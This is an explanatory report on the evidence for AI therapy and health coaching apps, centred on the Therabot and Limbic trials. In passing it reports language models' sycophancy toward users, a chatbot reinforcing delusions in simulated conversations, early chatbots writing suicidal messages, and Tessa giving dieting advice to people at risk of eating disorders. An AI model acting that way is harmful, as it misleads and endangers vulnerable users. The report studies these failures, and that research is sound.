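# AI self-help, therapy and health coaching apps: are they safe and effective?

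## What these apps are and how their effects are measured

AI self-help, therapy and health coaching apps are consumer programs in which a language model produces much of what the user reads. A language model is software that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to generate new text. People use these apps to talk through a low mood, practise exercises from psychotherapy, keep up a habit or count calories. Whether an app helps depends on the product, the user and what researchers compare it with.

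### Kinds of app

Apps use AI models in several ways, each with its own kind of error. In a therapy chatbot, the model writes each reply while the user waits, so nobody checks it first. Other companies use a model to write exercises or lessons in advance, so a clinician can read them before release. Photo food logs use a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to identify the food on a plate and estimate the portion, and the typical error is a wrong number. A model may also have written the app's code, which can cause errors such as adding up a questionnaire incorrectly, even if people wrote all the text the app shows.

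A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is built for any task, but some people use it for emotional support or health advice. A purpose-built app is designed and marketed for mental health, wellbeing, coaching or nutrition. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reports in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* on AI chatbots and mental health (2026) that developers describe their purpose-built chatbots as trained on mental health data and therapeutic techniques. However, a purpose-built app may send the user's words to the same commercial model that runs a general-purpose chatbot, with a different screen, some filters and a system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not see).

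Chatbots for emotional support are much older than language models. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, picked out a keyword and turned it into a question, so a user who mentioned trouble with their mother was asked to say more about her. Woebot, founded in 2017 and often called the first therapy chatbot, held far richer conversations but seems to have relied on scripts throughout (*Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*, 2026). Its company closed the app in 2025, citing regulation as a key factor (Torous and Cipriani, *A Paradigm Shift in Progress*, 2025). Wysa, another early app, began with rules and has since added generative AI. A scripted chatbot can only send sentences that somebody wrote, so it is repetitive, but a reviewer can find its worst possible reply in advance.

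### Who uses them, and why people disagree about them

KFF, a health policy research organisation, surveyed 1,343 US adults for its *Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* (March 2026). In the past year, 32% had turned to AI for health advice and 16% had done so for their mental health. The mental health figure was 28% among adults under 30, and 30% among people without health insurance compared with 14% among the insured. KFF's June 2026 edition of the poll found that 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. According to GAO, nearly one in five Americans aged 12 to 21 reported asking a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025.

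Other estimates are higher. Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support* reports 24% of a representative sample of 2,000 US adults, and *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) cites surveys ranging from 24% to 48.7%. Much of the variation probably comes from whom the surveys asked and what period they covered. KFF asked all adults about the past year, while some other surveys asked only people who already use chatbots, or asked about any use ever. KFF also asked about AI tools in general, so its figures include both ChatGPT and dedicated therapy apps.

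The case for these apps starts with the shortage of other care. Bory (2025) writes in *Balancing innovation and evidence in the use of AI chatbots* that more than a third of the US population lives in an area with an officially recognised shortage of mental health workers. In *It's Not Only Attention We Need*, Bucher, Egger and colleagues (2025) also cite long waits for a first appointment, cost and stigma as barriers. A chatbot is cheap, private and available at any hour. Speed seems to matter most to users. In KFF's March poll, 65% of people who had used AI for health gave quick information or support as a major reason, while 19% named the cost of seeing a provider and 18% the lack of a regular provider or an appointment.

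Critics, however, say that the benefit is unproven, that chatbots miss crises and that users trust them too much. GAO reports that the Food and Drug Administration had authorised no chatbot for mental health care as of November 2026, and that experts want more high-quality trials. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes new research that found chatbots good at spotting distress but often poor at referring users to help. Of the people who had used AI for mental health, 62% told KFF that they trusted it at least a fair amount to give reliable information on the subject, and only 42% had followed up with a professional. The 42% figure is hard to interpret because some of the others may have used the chatbot instead of seeing a therapist, while some may have had no therapist to see. An app could easily be worse than seeing a therapist but better than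 getting no care.

### A thought record

Most therapy apps borrow from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured therapy in which people test unhelpful thoughts and change what they do. CBT is the most studied psychotherapy for depression and anxiety, according to Gong, Yao and colleagues' *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (2026). One of its standard written exercises is the thought record.

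Suppose Sam's manager sends a message asking, "Can we talk tomorrow?" Sam writes down the situation, the thought it prompted ("I'm going to lose my job"), and the feeling and its strength (anxiety, 80 out of 100). Sam then lists the evidence for the thought (two colleagues lost their jobs in the spring) and against it (the manager praised Sam's last report and sends messages like this most weeks). Next, Sam writes a thought that fits all of the evidence ("This is probably about the project, and if it isn't I'll know tomorrow") and rates the anxiety again, at 45. A therapist might also suggest an action, such as asking the manager what the meeting is about.

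A paper worksheet gives every user the same blank boxes, and a scripted chatbot asks every user the same questions one at a time. If a company used a language model in advance, the model wrote the instructions and the worked example. In a live chatbot, the model reads Sam's first line and generates a question tailored to that particular fear, perhaps about how earlier meetings with this manager went. Such a question may well get Sam further than a blank box. But the model can also write the balanced thought itself, which leaves Sam with nothing to practise. It can also agree that the job is in danger, since language models tend towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with users and flattering them.

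### Scores and comparison groups

Trials mostly use two short questionnaires to measure whether users get better. The PHQ-9 has nine questions about symptoms of depression over the past two weeks, such as low mood and poor sleep. Each is scored from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), for a total between 0 and 27. The GAD-7 uses the same format for anxiety, with seven questions and a total between 0 and 21. Higher scores mean worse symptoms, and clinicians commonly treat 10 or above as at least moderate. Both questionnaires are quick and well tested, but they rely on what people report about themselves, and someone who expects an app to work may rate their symptoms slightly lower after using it.

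Symptom scores can fall even if an app has no effect, because people tend to download a therapy app when they feel at their worst, and bad spells often ease without help. A single-arm study, which follows users over time with no comparison group, cannot separate the app's effect from this natural improvement. A randomised trial can, because it assigns people by chance to the app or to a comparison group. What the result means depends on what the comparison group receives.

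With a waitlist control, the comparison group gets nothing during the trial and receives the app afterwards. Torous and Cipriani write that "almost anything is superior to a waitlist control", so such a trial can show that an app is feasible but not that it works as therapy. People on a waitlist know they are missing out, and they get none of the attention, structure or hope that comes with any plausible activity. An active control gives the comparison group a workbook, a journal or a different chatbot, which provides some of these benefits.

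Trials usually report results as an effect size called Cohen's d, which is a difference in average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. About 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. In an invented trial, the app group's PHQ-9 score falls by 6 points, the waitlist group's falls by 3, and the standard deviation is 5. The change within the app group is 6 ÷ 5, or d = 1.2, which sounds very large, but the difference between the groups is (6 − 3) ÷ 5, or d = 0.6. If the comparison group had instead used a good workbook and improved by 5 points, the same improvement in the app group would have given d = 0.2.

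| Comparison (invented figures) | App group falls by | Comparison group falls by | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after, app users only | 6 | none | 1.2 |
| App against waitlist | 6 | 3 | 0.6 |
| App against workbook | 6 | 5 | 0.2 |

All three numbers are arithmetically correct, and a company is free to advertise the first.

In trials, differences between groups are usually modest. *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities, Revisited* (Birk, Kochhar and colleagues, 2026), an editorial, cites a pooled analysis of 176 trials of mental health apps with effects of 0.26 to 0.28, and another of 39 chatbot trials with effects of 0.28 to 0.31. These figures are Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d corrected for small samples. If scores on the 27-point PHQ-9 have a standard deviation of 5 points, an effect of 0.3 is a difference of 1.5 points.

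The effects of generative chatbots vary widely around the average. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 14 randomised trials with 6,314 participants and also found an average effect of 0.30, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.004 to 0.59, so the true average could be close to zero. The prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting would plausibly fall, ran from −0.85 to 1.67, which includes both serious harm and very large benefit. The evidence of benefit is weaker for anxiety than for depression. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (2026) found an effect of 0.40 on depression across ten studies and essentially none on anxiety across eight.

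Zhang and colleagues excluded trials whose comparison group also used a chatbot, so their average cannot show whether the therapy matters or whether any friendly conversation would work as well. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, tested this by assigning 185 adults to a purpose-built therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. According to Birk and colleagues, both chatbots did better than questionnaires alone and reduced depression by similar amounts. This was a pilot with about sixty people per group, and a trial that small can easily miss a difference of 0.3. Still, the result fits another that the editorial cites, in which purpose-built digital programs differed by less than 0.15 from a curated library of popular online content. Some of an app's effect probably comes from people doing something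 credible about their problem, regardless of what it is.

### The app in the trial and the app on sale

An app trial tests whatever version the company was running at the time, and that version can later change, unlike a drug's molecule, which stays the same after approval. According to Birk and colleagues, an app's results depend on the base model, the interface, the system prompt, the safety filters and the setting in which people use it. The company or the model's supplier can change nearly all of these without renaming the app.

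*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a paper on fairness audits of language models, distinguishes two ways this happens. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model but changes how it is delivered, for example through new safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model, and the old name may point to a new one. In both cases, the tester enters the same name as before, and nothing in the reply indicates the change.

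The changes can be large. Bing Zhang (2026) recalls in *Same Name, Moving Target*, a letter about research reviews that pool results under one model name, that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between its March and June 2023 versions. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) describe a test closer to therapy. They had a second model play a user with manic, delusional or conspiratorial ideas in fourteen 20-turn conversations per condition. They then counted helpful behaviours, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and harmful ones, such as reinforcing a delusion. They worked partly through the API, which other companies' software uses to access a model. In August 2025, ChatGPT-5 produced roughly ten times as many harmful behaviours as helpful ones. In October, with the same prompts and under the same name, the ratio was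 reversed. Fourteen simulated conversations are too few to establish the exact ratio, but chance is unlikely to explain a reversal of that size.

Kirgis and colleagues also found that an older model, ChatGPT-4o, referred the simulated user to help 40 times as often in the ChatGPT app as through the API. A company that builds a wellbeing app on the API therefore cannot assume that its app has the same protections as ChatGPT. Researchers who test only the API are also not testing the product that the public uses.

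*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) found that newer models, except Grok, generally showed less concerning behaviour than older ones. The published evidence lags behind the newest models. Zhang and colleagues finished their search in March 2025, so every trial in their average used a model from before that spring. In *Authors' Reply* (2026), Johnson, Leung and Chan respond to Bing Zhang's letter about their own review. They agree that a pooled figure for "GPT-4" averages several related models, and ask future studies to report the exact version, the test date, the access route and the prompts.

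Birk and colleagues go further and call research on retired models generally of historical interest. That seems right for safety, where a result reversed within two months, but it is probably too harsh for benefit. The average effect is nearly the same for newer chatbots as for mental health apps in general, so an old trial with a good comparison group still gives a reasonable first estimate of how much a new app will help.

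## Therabot: the first randomised trial of a generative therapy chatbot

Therabot is a therapy chatbot that Nicholas Jacobson, a clinical psychologist, and Michael Heinz, a psychiatrist, have been developing at Dartmouth College since 2019. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) reported the first randomised trial of a generative chatbot as a treatment for mental health symptoms. Among people with depression who used the app, symptoms fell by an average of 51%, according to Dartmouth's press release, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*. People on the waitlist also improved, by about half as much, so the app can account for only part of that fall.

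### How the team built Therabot

The team's first two chatbots failed. According to The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025), the first wrote despairing and suicidal messages, and the second repeated the worst clichés of psychotherapy, always blaming the user's problems on their parents. The team made its own training material for the version in the trial. Research assistants wrote text conversations that used CBT and other techniques, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders*, a copy of the trial's registration, and experts curated the collection. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a blog review of the paper, puts development at more than 100,000 hours of work, or roughly fifty years full-time for one person.

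The Therabot team fine-tuned two existing language models, Falcon-7B and LLaMA 2-70B, according to *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples so that its replies resemble them. The team used QLoRA, a method that reduces the computing resources needed by compressing the original model, keeping it fixed and training only a small set of added values.

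The app passes each user message to the model, along with instructions and the conversation so far. A separate model screens messages for signs of a crisis. Therabot might reply to a user who feels nervous and overwhelmed, "Let's take a step back and ask why you feel that way." Jacobson told Dartmouth that more than 90% of replies in tests of earlier versions followed good therapeutic practice. That was enough for the team to go ahead with a supervised trial, but a user could still get a poor reply every ten or twenty messages.

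### Who took part

The team recruited 210 adults across the United States through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Of these, 142 had symptoms of major depressive disorder, 116 had symptoms of generalised anxiety disorder and 89 were at high risk of an eating disorder. Many met more than one of these criteria.

Participants qualified by their scores on questionnaires such as the PHQ-9, which are a weaker basis for diagnosis than a clinician's assessment, although Dartmouth describes them as people with diagnoses. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care*, a review, points out that people in the eating disorder group were at raised risk of a disorder but did not have an established one. The team excluded people with bipolar disorder or active psychosis and people in treatment for active suicidality. An unsupervised chatbot is probably most dangerous for these people,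 and a public app has no reliable way to keep them out.

The team randomly assigned 106 people to Therabot and 104 to a waitlist. For four weeks, the app group received a daily prompt to chat and could start a conversation at any time. This group then kept the app for another four weeks without prompts. Both groups filled in questionnaires at the start, after four weeks and after eight weeks. Only seven people dropped out, so missing data is unlikely to have distorted the results much.

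### What the app added

Depression scores fell in both groups. The Mental Elf gives the average changes on the 27-point PHQ-9, and the last row below gives them as estimated percentages.

| Fall in PHQ-9 score | Therabot | Waitlist | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 weeks | 6.13 points | 2.63 points | 3.50 points |
| After 8 weeks | 7.93 points | 4.22 points | 3.71 points |
| After 8 weeks, as a share of the starting score (waitlist estimated) | 51% | about 27% | about 24 percentage points |

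The 51% is the fall in the app group's score after eight weeks. If 7.93 points is 51% of the starting score, the app group began at about 15.5. Because assignment was random, the waitlist group likely began at about the same level, which would make its fall of 4.22 points about 27%. The app therefore added roughly 24 percentage points, and the rest of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. Hepburn's *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now* misreports 51% as the fall after four weeks, when it was closer to 39%.

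The other two percentages that Dartmouth publicised, a 31% fall in anxiety symptoms and a 19% fall in concerns about body image and weight, also describe only the app group. Anxiety fell in the waitlist group too, so the app accounted for only part of the 31% fall.

The remaining difference is substantial. Based on the estimated starting score, the average app user finished at about 7.6 on the PHQ-9, below the usual cut-off of 10 for moderate depression, while the average person on the waitlist finished at about 11.3. The app group's average score fell by more than the 5 points that count as a meaningful improvement for an individual patient, and the waitlist group's average fall came close to 5 points by week eight.

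Individual changes in PHQ-9 scores had a standard deviation of about 6 points, so a difference of 3.5 to 3.7 points gives an effect size of roughly 0.6 for depression. The published effect sizes for anxiety, measured with the GAD-Q-IV questionnaire, were 0.84 after four weeks and 0.79 after eight. Those for weight concerns were 0.82 and 0.63. The 0.6 comes from simple division, and the team may have calculated its effect sizes differently, so depression did not necessarily respond less than the other two conditions.

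These effects are all at least twice the average of about 0.3 for chatbots in general. The anxiety result is especially unusual, since pooled trials of CBT chatbots show almost no effect on anxiety. But the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval was 0.38 to 1.30 for anxiety after four weeks, and 0.07 to 1.18 for weight concerns after eight weeks, a range that includes both a negligible effect and a very large one. Only 89 participants were at risk of an eating disorder, about 45 in each group.

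### How people used it

About 95% of the app group used Therabot at least once. On average, they sent 260 messages on 24 days and spent 6.18 hours with the app, or about eleven messages and 15 minutes per day of use. Dartmouth compares the total time to eight therapy sessions. The number of messages per person ranged from one to 1,557.

This is far more use than most mental health apps get. Hepburn cites research in which only 4% of people who downloaded such an app were still using it 15 days later. Therabot's more natural conversation may explain part of the difference, but participants had also signed up for a study and received a daily reminder. Participants were also probably more open to AI than most people, and about 60% had at least a bachelor's degree. The public may well use the same app less and benefit less from it.

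Participants also rated their working alliance with Therabot, meaning how much they felt a bond with it and agreed with it on goals and tasks. The average score was 3.59 (standard deviation 1.27), which Heinz and colleagues judged similar to the scores patients give therapists in outpatient care. The outpatient scores came from other studies, so the trial did not compare Therabot with therapists directly. Participants rated Therabot's similarity to a real therapist at 4.90 out of 7 on average, lower than their 6.42 for ease of use.

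In human therapy, a stronger alliance tends to go with better results, so the score is encouraging. It is harder to interpret for a chatbot, because a program that always agrees might also score well. Heinz told Valley News (2026) that language models can be sycophantic, and that some participants formed an alliance with Therabot and seemed disappointed when the trial ended. The team now ends each study with a formal hand-off.

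### The staff behind the app

People in the trial had human support as well as the app. If the crisis model detected a risk such as suicidal thoughts, the app showed a flashing button that connected the user directly to emergency services or a crisis line. A member of the care team would also call or text the user to assess the danger. Therabot kept the conversation going even if the user ignored both the button and the call. Jacobson told Hepburn that he would rather people stay with something they are already willing to use, and that cutting them off could do serious harm. The crisis model also raised false alarms, for instance when someone mentioned death but had no intention of acting.

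Staff also checked Therabot's replies, but only after the app had sent them. If a reply was inappropriate, they contacted the participant to correct it. Jacobson himself monitored all the messages during the trial, according to MedPath's *First clinical trial shows AI therapy bot effective for depression and anxiety*.

Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, some of which gave medical advice. The app group had 106 people, so there was about one safety intervention for every seven participants and one correction for every eight. These ratios may overstate how many people were involved, because some may have needed staff more than once. The group sent roughly 26,000 messages, so staff corrected about one reply in 2,000.

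At the trial's rates, a public app with 100,000 users would need about 14,000 safety interventions and 12,000 corrections over a similar period. These estimates are imprecise because the trial recorded only 15 interventions and 13 corrections, and the true rates could easily be 50% lower or higher. The app's users would also differ from the trial's participants, since many would have milder symptoms and some would be high-risk people of the kind the trial excluded.

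An app without such staff would leave those 12,000 replies uncorrected. A user in danger would still see a crisis button if the company had built one, but no one would call them. Staff oversight matters a great deal for people at risk of eating disorders, to whom another chatbot, Tessa, gave dieting advice. It would not be practical for staff to read every message in a large app, because 100,000 people writing as much as the participants did would send 26 million. A company would have to use software to choose which conversations staff read, and the trial did not test how safe that is.

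Few other projects supervise their chatbots as closely as the Dartmouth team did. Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of generative mental health chatbots and found limited human oversight, mostly underdeveloped procedures for referring people in crisis, and little systematic monitoring of harm. Jacobson rejects the idea that his results support the therapy apps already on sale. "Quite the opposite," he said, according to MedPath, because most companies do not seem to train their models on evidence-based practice and probably have no trained researchers watching the conversations.

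### Objections to the trial

Linda Michaels, a psychologist who chairs the Psychotherapy Action Network, objected to the trial in a letter published by MindSite News, *Therabot Study Flawed and Biased*. She argues that a waitlist is too weak a comparison, since talking about a problem usually helps, even if only to a friend, a pet or a journal. The trial cannot rule this out, because six hours of writing about one's feelings might do some good even if the replies contained no therapy. Participants also knew which group they were in.

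Heinz and colleagues largely accept the point. They tried to give both groups similar amounts of contact with the researchers, and say future trials should include an active control and a comparison with in-person therapy of similar length. Jacobson's public statements go further. He told Dartmouth that the results were comparable to "gold-standard cognitive therapy", and MPR News' *The (artificial intelligence) therapist can see you now* (2025) reported that trained bots can match or outperform human clinicians. The trial assigned no participants to a clinician, so the comparison rests on other trials with different patients and control groups. His claim is a reasonable hypothesis for the next trial to test.

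The trial also doesn't show whether Therabot's special training matters. Heinz told Valley News that there is "a big difference" between using Therabot and ChatGPT for mental health symptoms. That may be true of safety, but the pilot by Kuta and colleagues gives some reason to doubt it for benefit, because a purpose-built chatbot and ordinary ChatGPT reduced depression by similar amounts. Trials of other products, including Limbic, have used active controls.

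Michaels also objects that the people who developed Therabot ran the study. Dartmouth College, their employer, funded it. Random assignment limits how much developers can bias a result, and participants filled in the questionnaires themselves, but the research team still chooses what to measure. In trials.co's *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders* (2023), an early copy of the registration, the main measure of eating disorder symptoms is the EDE-QS questionnaire. The published paper uses the Weight Concerns Scale instead. The change is harmless if the team made it before seeing any results, and it does not affect the findings on depression and anxiety. A trial by researchers with no stake in Therabot would best answer this objection, and the need for one has grown since Jacobson and Heinz founded a company to bring it to market.

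The trial also lasted only eight weeks, a limitation Heinz and colleagues acknowledge, and they call for longer studies. Between weeks four and eight, when the daily prompts had stopped, the app group's advantage held for depression but shrank slightly for anxiety and more for weight concerns. Participants had the app throughout, so nobody knows how they would have fared after losing it. Michaels adds that people want more from therapy than lower symptom scores, such as better relationships and a better understanding of themselves. Eight weeks is probably too short to see much change of that kind, and the trial's main outcomes didn't cover it.

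Dominic Candido, a psychologist who was not involved in the project, praises Therabot's basis in CBT but worries about its constant availability. He limits his own patients' access to him between sessions, and told Valley News that a tool people can reach at any hour may make them dependent on it. Jacobson sees constant availability as a benefit because some participants wrote to Therabot about insomnia in the middle of the night and got help then. Heinz accepts that attachment is a risk but says over-dependence also occurs with human therapists. Eight weeks of data cannot show whether constant availability does more good than harm over a year.

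### Since the trial

By July 2026, Therabot was in beta testing, and several trials in different clinical settings were finishing or about to start, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). Dartmouth didn't describe the comparison groups, so it is unclear whether any of these trials has an active control. Geisel School of Medicine's *The Therabot Will See You Now* quotes Jacobson as writing in *Science* the same month that the team expects its approach could bring "a regime change in the field". Larger trials with active controls would be needed before that could happen.

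Jacobson and Heinz's company, Therabot Labs, plans to release the chatbot eventually, with clinical monitoring of safety and results. In August 2026 it was available only to participants in approved studies, and Heinz could not tell Valley News when or whether it would go on sale. He doubts the Food and Drug Administration will ever approve it, because the agency is used to products that stay the same. He also said the team had trained its own model from scratch, whereas Olisaeloka and colleagues describe the trial version as a fine-tuned combination of existing models. If the team has replaced the model since the trial, the 2025 results apply only indirectly to the current Therabot.

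Anyone searching online for Therabot may instead find one of two unrelated products with the same name: a GPT-4 tool that analyses chat logs for relationship problems, or a subscription wellness app with mood tracking.

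## Limbic: AI-written CBT compared with workbooks, other chatbots and therapists

Limbic Care is a CBT app from Limbic, a London company whose software some patients of the UK's National Health Service (NHS) use alongside therapy. In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) compared the app with a digital workbook containing the same CBT material, which is a harder test than comparing it with a waitlist. People used the app far more than the workbook, but symptoms of depression and anxiety fell by about the same amount in both groups.

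### Six weeks with an app or a workbook

The team recruited 540 US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants scored at least 9 on the PHQ-9 or at least 7 on the GAD-7 when they signed up, and none was in therapy. The team excluded people who said they were at risk of harming themselves or others. It randomly assigned 322 people to the app and 218 to the workbook, and later removed nine people in the workbook group who had also used the app.

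Participants chose a course on low mood, worry or sleep. The workbook presented the lessons and exercises as text, pictures and blank boxes. In the app, a chatbot led users through the same exercises. Users could also talk freely about their feelings or start a guided session, in which the chatbot explored a problem and then suggested an exercise. The researchers paid people to fill in weekly surveys but not to use the materials, and no therapist supported either group.

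| Over six weeks | Limbic Care | Workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Times opened | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Minutes of use | 60.7 | 15.9 |
| Fall in PHQ-9 score | 2.67 points | 2.68 points |
| Fall in GAD-7 score | 2.46 points | 3.13 points |
| People reporting any adverse event | 37% | 38% |

The gap in use widened over time. In the sixth week, app users averaged 5.2 minutes and workbook users half a minute. These figures probably overstate the app's advantage, because 21 people printed the workbook and the team could not track their use of it on paper. A conversation also takes longer than reading the same lesson, so more time does not necessarily mean more learning. Even an hour over six weeks is little compared with the more than six hours that the average Therabot user spent.

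The app did not reduce symptoms more than the workbook, although McFadyen and colleagues had expected it to. Anxiety fell slightly more in the workbook group, perhaps because that group started about one point higher. The trial was large enough to make this result fairly firm. Multiplying the team's weekly estimates by six gives 95% confidence intervals that put the app's advantage at no more than about 0.4 points for anxiety and 0.9 points for depression. Few people would notice a 0.9-point difference on the 27-point depression questionnaire.

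The trial had no waitlist, so it is harder to tell whether both treatments worked or neither did. McFadyen and colleagues favour the first explanation. They say that scores fell by more than they typically do on a waitlist, and that people who used their materials for longer improved faster in both groups. But the Therabot waitlist group's PHQ-9 score fell by 2.63 points in four weeks, although that group had more severe symptoms and so more room to improve. People who keep going with a workbook may also be the ones who would have recovered anyway. The average person in the workbook group looked at the workbook for 16 minutes in six weeks, which seems too little to explain much of the improvement. Natural recovery probably accounts for most of the fall in both groups.

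The team also looked at whether some features of the app worked better than others. Anxiety fell more among app users who completed more guided sessions. The 94 people who used guided sessions also improved more in daily functioning than 90 people who had made real use of the workbook, though not in depression, anxiety or sleep. But participants chose whether to try guided sessions, and the team ran many such comparisons without correcting for the number of tests. McFadyen and colleagues treat the finding as a hypothesis and suggest a trial that gives the feature to some users at random.

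Safety looked similar in the two groups. App users reported 190 adverse events of any kind, including infections and family arguments. Only one (about 0.5%, misprinted in the paper as 0.05%) was a complaint about the app, for not relieving stress at work. No event met the international standard for a serious adverse event. This is reassuring for people like the participants, but with no cases in a group of 322, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1 in 100. The trial had also excluded the people most likely to come to harm.

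### How the cognitive layer works

Limbic's main technical claim concerns what it calls a cognitive layer, a set of programs that sits between the user and an ordinary language model. If Sam, the worried employee from the earlier thought record, types "I'm going to lose my job" into the app, the system handles the message in roughly four steps, according to McFadyen and colleagues.

1. Classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories, check the message for signs of a crisis, requests for information and other clinically relevant content.
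2. If they detect a crisis, the app directs Sam to crisis services. If Sam has asked a factual question about therapy, the app takes the answer from a library of approved content, so the language model does not have to make one up.
3. In other cases, the layer adjusts the language model's instructions to suit what the classifiers found, and the model writes a reply.
4. The layer checks whether the reply is clinically appropriate.

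In a guided session, the layer also controls the order of the conversation. It has the model ask about the problem first, uses classifiers to identify a pattern in the answers, and then recommends an exercise that fits it. For Sam, who is predicting a disaster from one short message, the exercise might be a thought record.

This design automates some of what the Therabot team did by reading messages. It scales much better, but it catches only problems that the classifiers recognise. Limbic also runs fixed versions of its language models, so a supplier's update should not change the app without the company's knowledge. Such updates are one of the main reasons trial results for these apps go out of date.

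### Skill in a single session

Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues tested whether Limbic's layer makes a language model better at CBT in *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). Each of 227 participants had one live text session with a standalone model (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini or Llama 3), the same kind of model with the layer added, or a licensed CBT therapist. Without being told who or what had conducted the sessions, 22 clinicians scored the anonymised transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, a standard measure of how well a therapist delivers CBT.

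According to Limbic's summary, models with the layer scored 43% higher on average than the same models without it, and higher than the human therapists. Clinicians rated about 74% of the AI sessions higher than the top 10% of human sessions. The layer helped all four models by similar amounts, which suggests that the structure around a model matters a good deal. However, participants' ratings of the AI and the therapists were statistically indistinguishable.

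The comparison with therapists is weaker than the comparison between models. *AI Outperformed Therapists*, a blog post by the care provider Emora Health, says the study included six therapists, so a few unusually good or poor ones could have changed the result. The therapists also had to type, so they could not hear a client's voice or see a face. Working in text does not put a language model at the same disadvantage.

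A high score means that experts saw good CBT technique in the transcript, but nobody could judge from one session whether the client recovered. In one of Limbic's two studies, its AI outscored licensed therapists. In the other, its app did no better than a workbook that people opened four times. The studies tested different things, and most of the app's users may never have seen it at its best, since fewer than a third of them count as users of guided sessions. Still, the first result does not show that the app would match a course of therapy.

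To see whether skill was linked to recovery, Rollwage and colleagues also analysed 19,674 transcripts from 8,920 people who had used the app outside the experiment. Some were members of the public in North America, and others were NHS patients who also had a human therapist. Over about ten weeks, 52% of the people with the most exposure to the cognitive layer recovered, compared with 33% of those with less. But the researchers didn't assign people to high or low exposure. The layer is mostly active during structured exercises, so people with high exposure were largely those who did the exercises, and they may have been more motivated or less ill.

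When planning the workbook trial, McFadyen and colleagues examined Limbic's earlier data on 240 NHS patients in CBT. Those who had chosen to install the app improved by about 0.8 points more on the GAD-7 than those who had not. This advantage disappeared when the trial assigned the app at random. This may be partly because the NHS patients had therapists and the trial participants did not, but self-selection could explain the whole difference between the two results.

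The same caution applies to an observational study of 244 patients in which Limbic Care was added to human-led group therapy. Medical Device Network reports that patients offered the app attended 42% more sessions than those given ordinary workbooks and had a 25% higher recovery rate. Habicht (2025) concludes that the combination is promising. Clinicians pointed these patients to relevant parts of the app each week, which might be what the trial participants lacked. A randomised trial of the combination would be worth running.

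Limbic employees, some of whom also hold university posts, wrote the studies. The company's staff also wrote the workbook; they were certified CBT therapists and modelled it on NHS materials. The company could have favoured its app by writing a poor workbook, but the app did not outperform the workbook, so this conflict of interest casts little doubt on the trial's main finding. It matters more for the skill ratings, because they favour the product and no outside group has yet repeated the test.

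### Other ratings of AI-written CBT

University researchers have reported less favorable results. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which Arthur Bran Herbener and colleagues at Aarhus University in Denmark gave 65 students with mild to moderate problems, such as worry or perfectionism, a 30-minute session with a CBT chatbot. As in Limbic's system, a second program monitored the conversation. It tracked the time and prompted the chatbot to move from building rapport to understanding the problem, trying a technique and closing the session.

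Trained graduate students rated the transcripts on essentially the same 66-point scale that Limbic used, on which 40 counts as adequate. The chatbot scored at least 40 in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, compared with 40.3 for human therapists across 18 earlier studies, and the gap was not statistically significant when the team used only the six best of those studies. The chatbot did better than therapists at general skills such as showing empathy, but worse at finding a client's key beliefs, helping clients reach their own insights and adapting a technique to the person.

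The Aarhus raters knew they were scoring a chatbot, and the human therapists' scores came from different clients and raters. Limbic's study is stronger in both respects. Its AI may also be better. But the Aarhus scores varied, so the average across 65 sessions may not reflect the session a user gets. Herbener told Dolan that skill in delivering therapy "is not the same as clinical effectiveness", and that the rating scale may miss faults specific to language models, such as sycophancy.

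In *Assessing the Effectiveness of LLMs in Delivering Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, Bedi, Bucur and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in small, older models. They took 17 role-played CBT sessions from YouTube and had five models write the therapist's next line at each point. The real therapists scored higher than every model on five of six skills, including focus and having a consistent strategy. Two models beat them at guided discovery, which means asking questions that help clients draw their own conclusions. GPT-4o scored the responses, so these results carry less weight than clinicians' ratings would.

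Bedi and colleagues also tried giving the models relevant passages from CBT tutorials. Four of the five models then scored lower on every skill. This setup also showed the models only the last three turns of the conversation, which could explain the drop, and the passages did not make up for the missing context.

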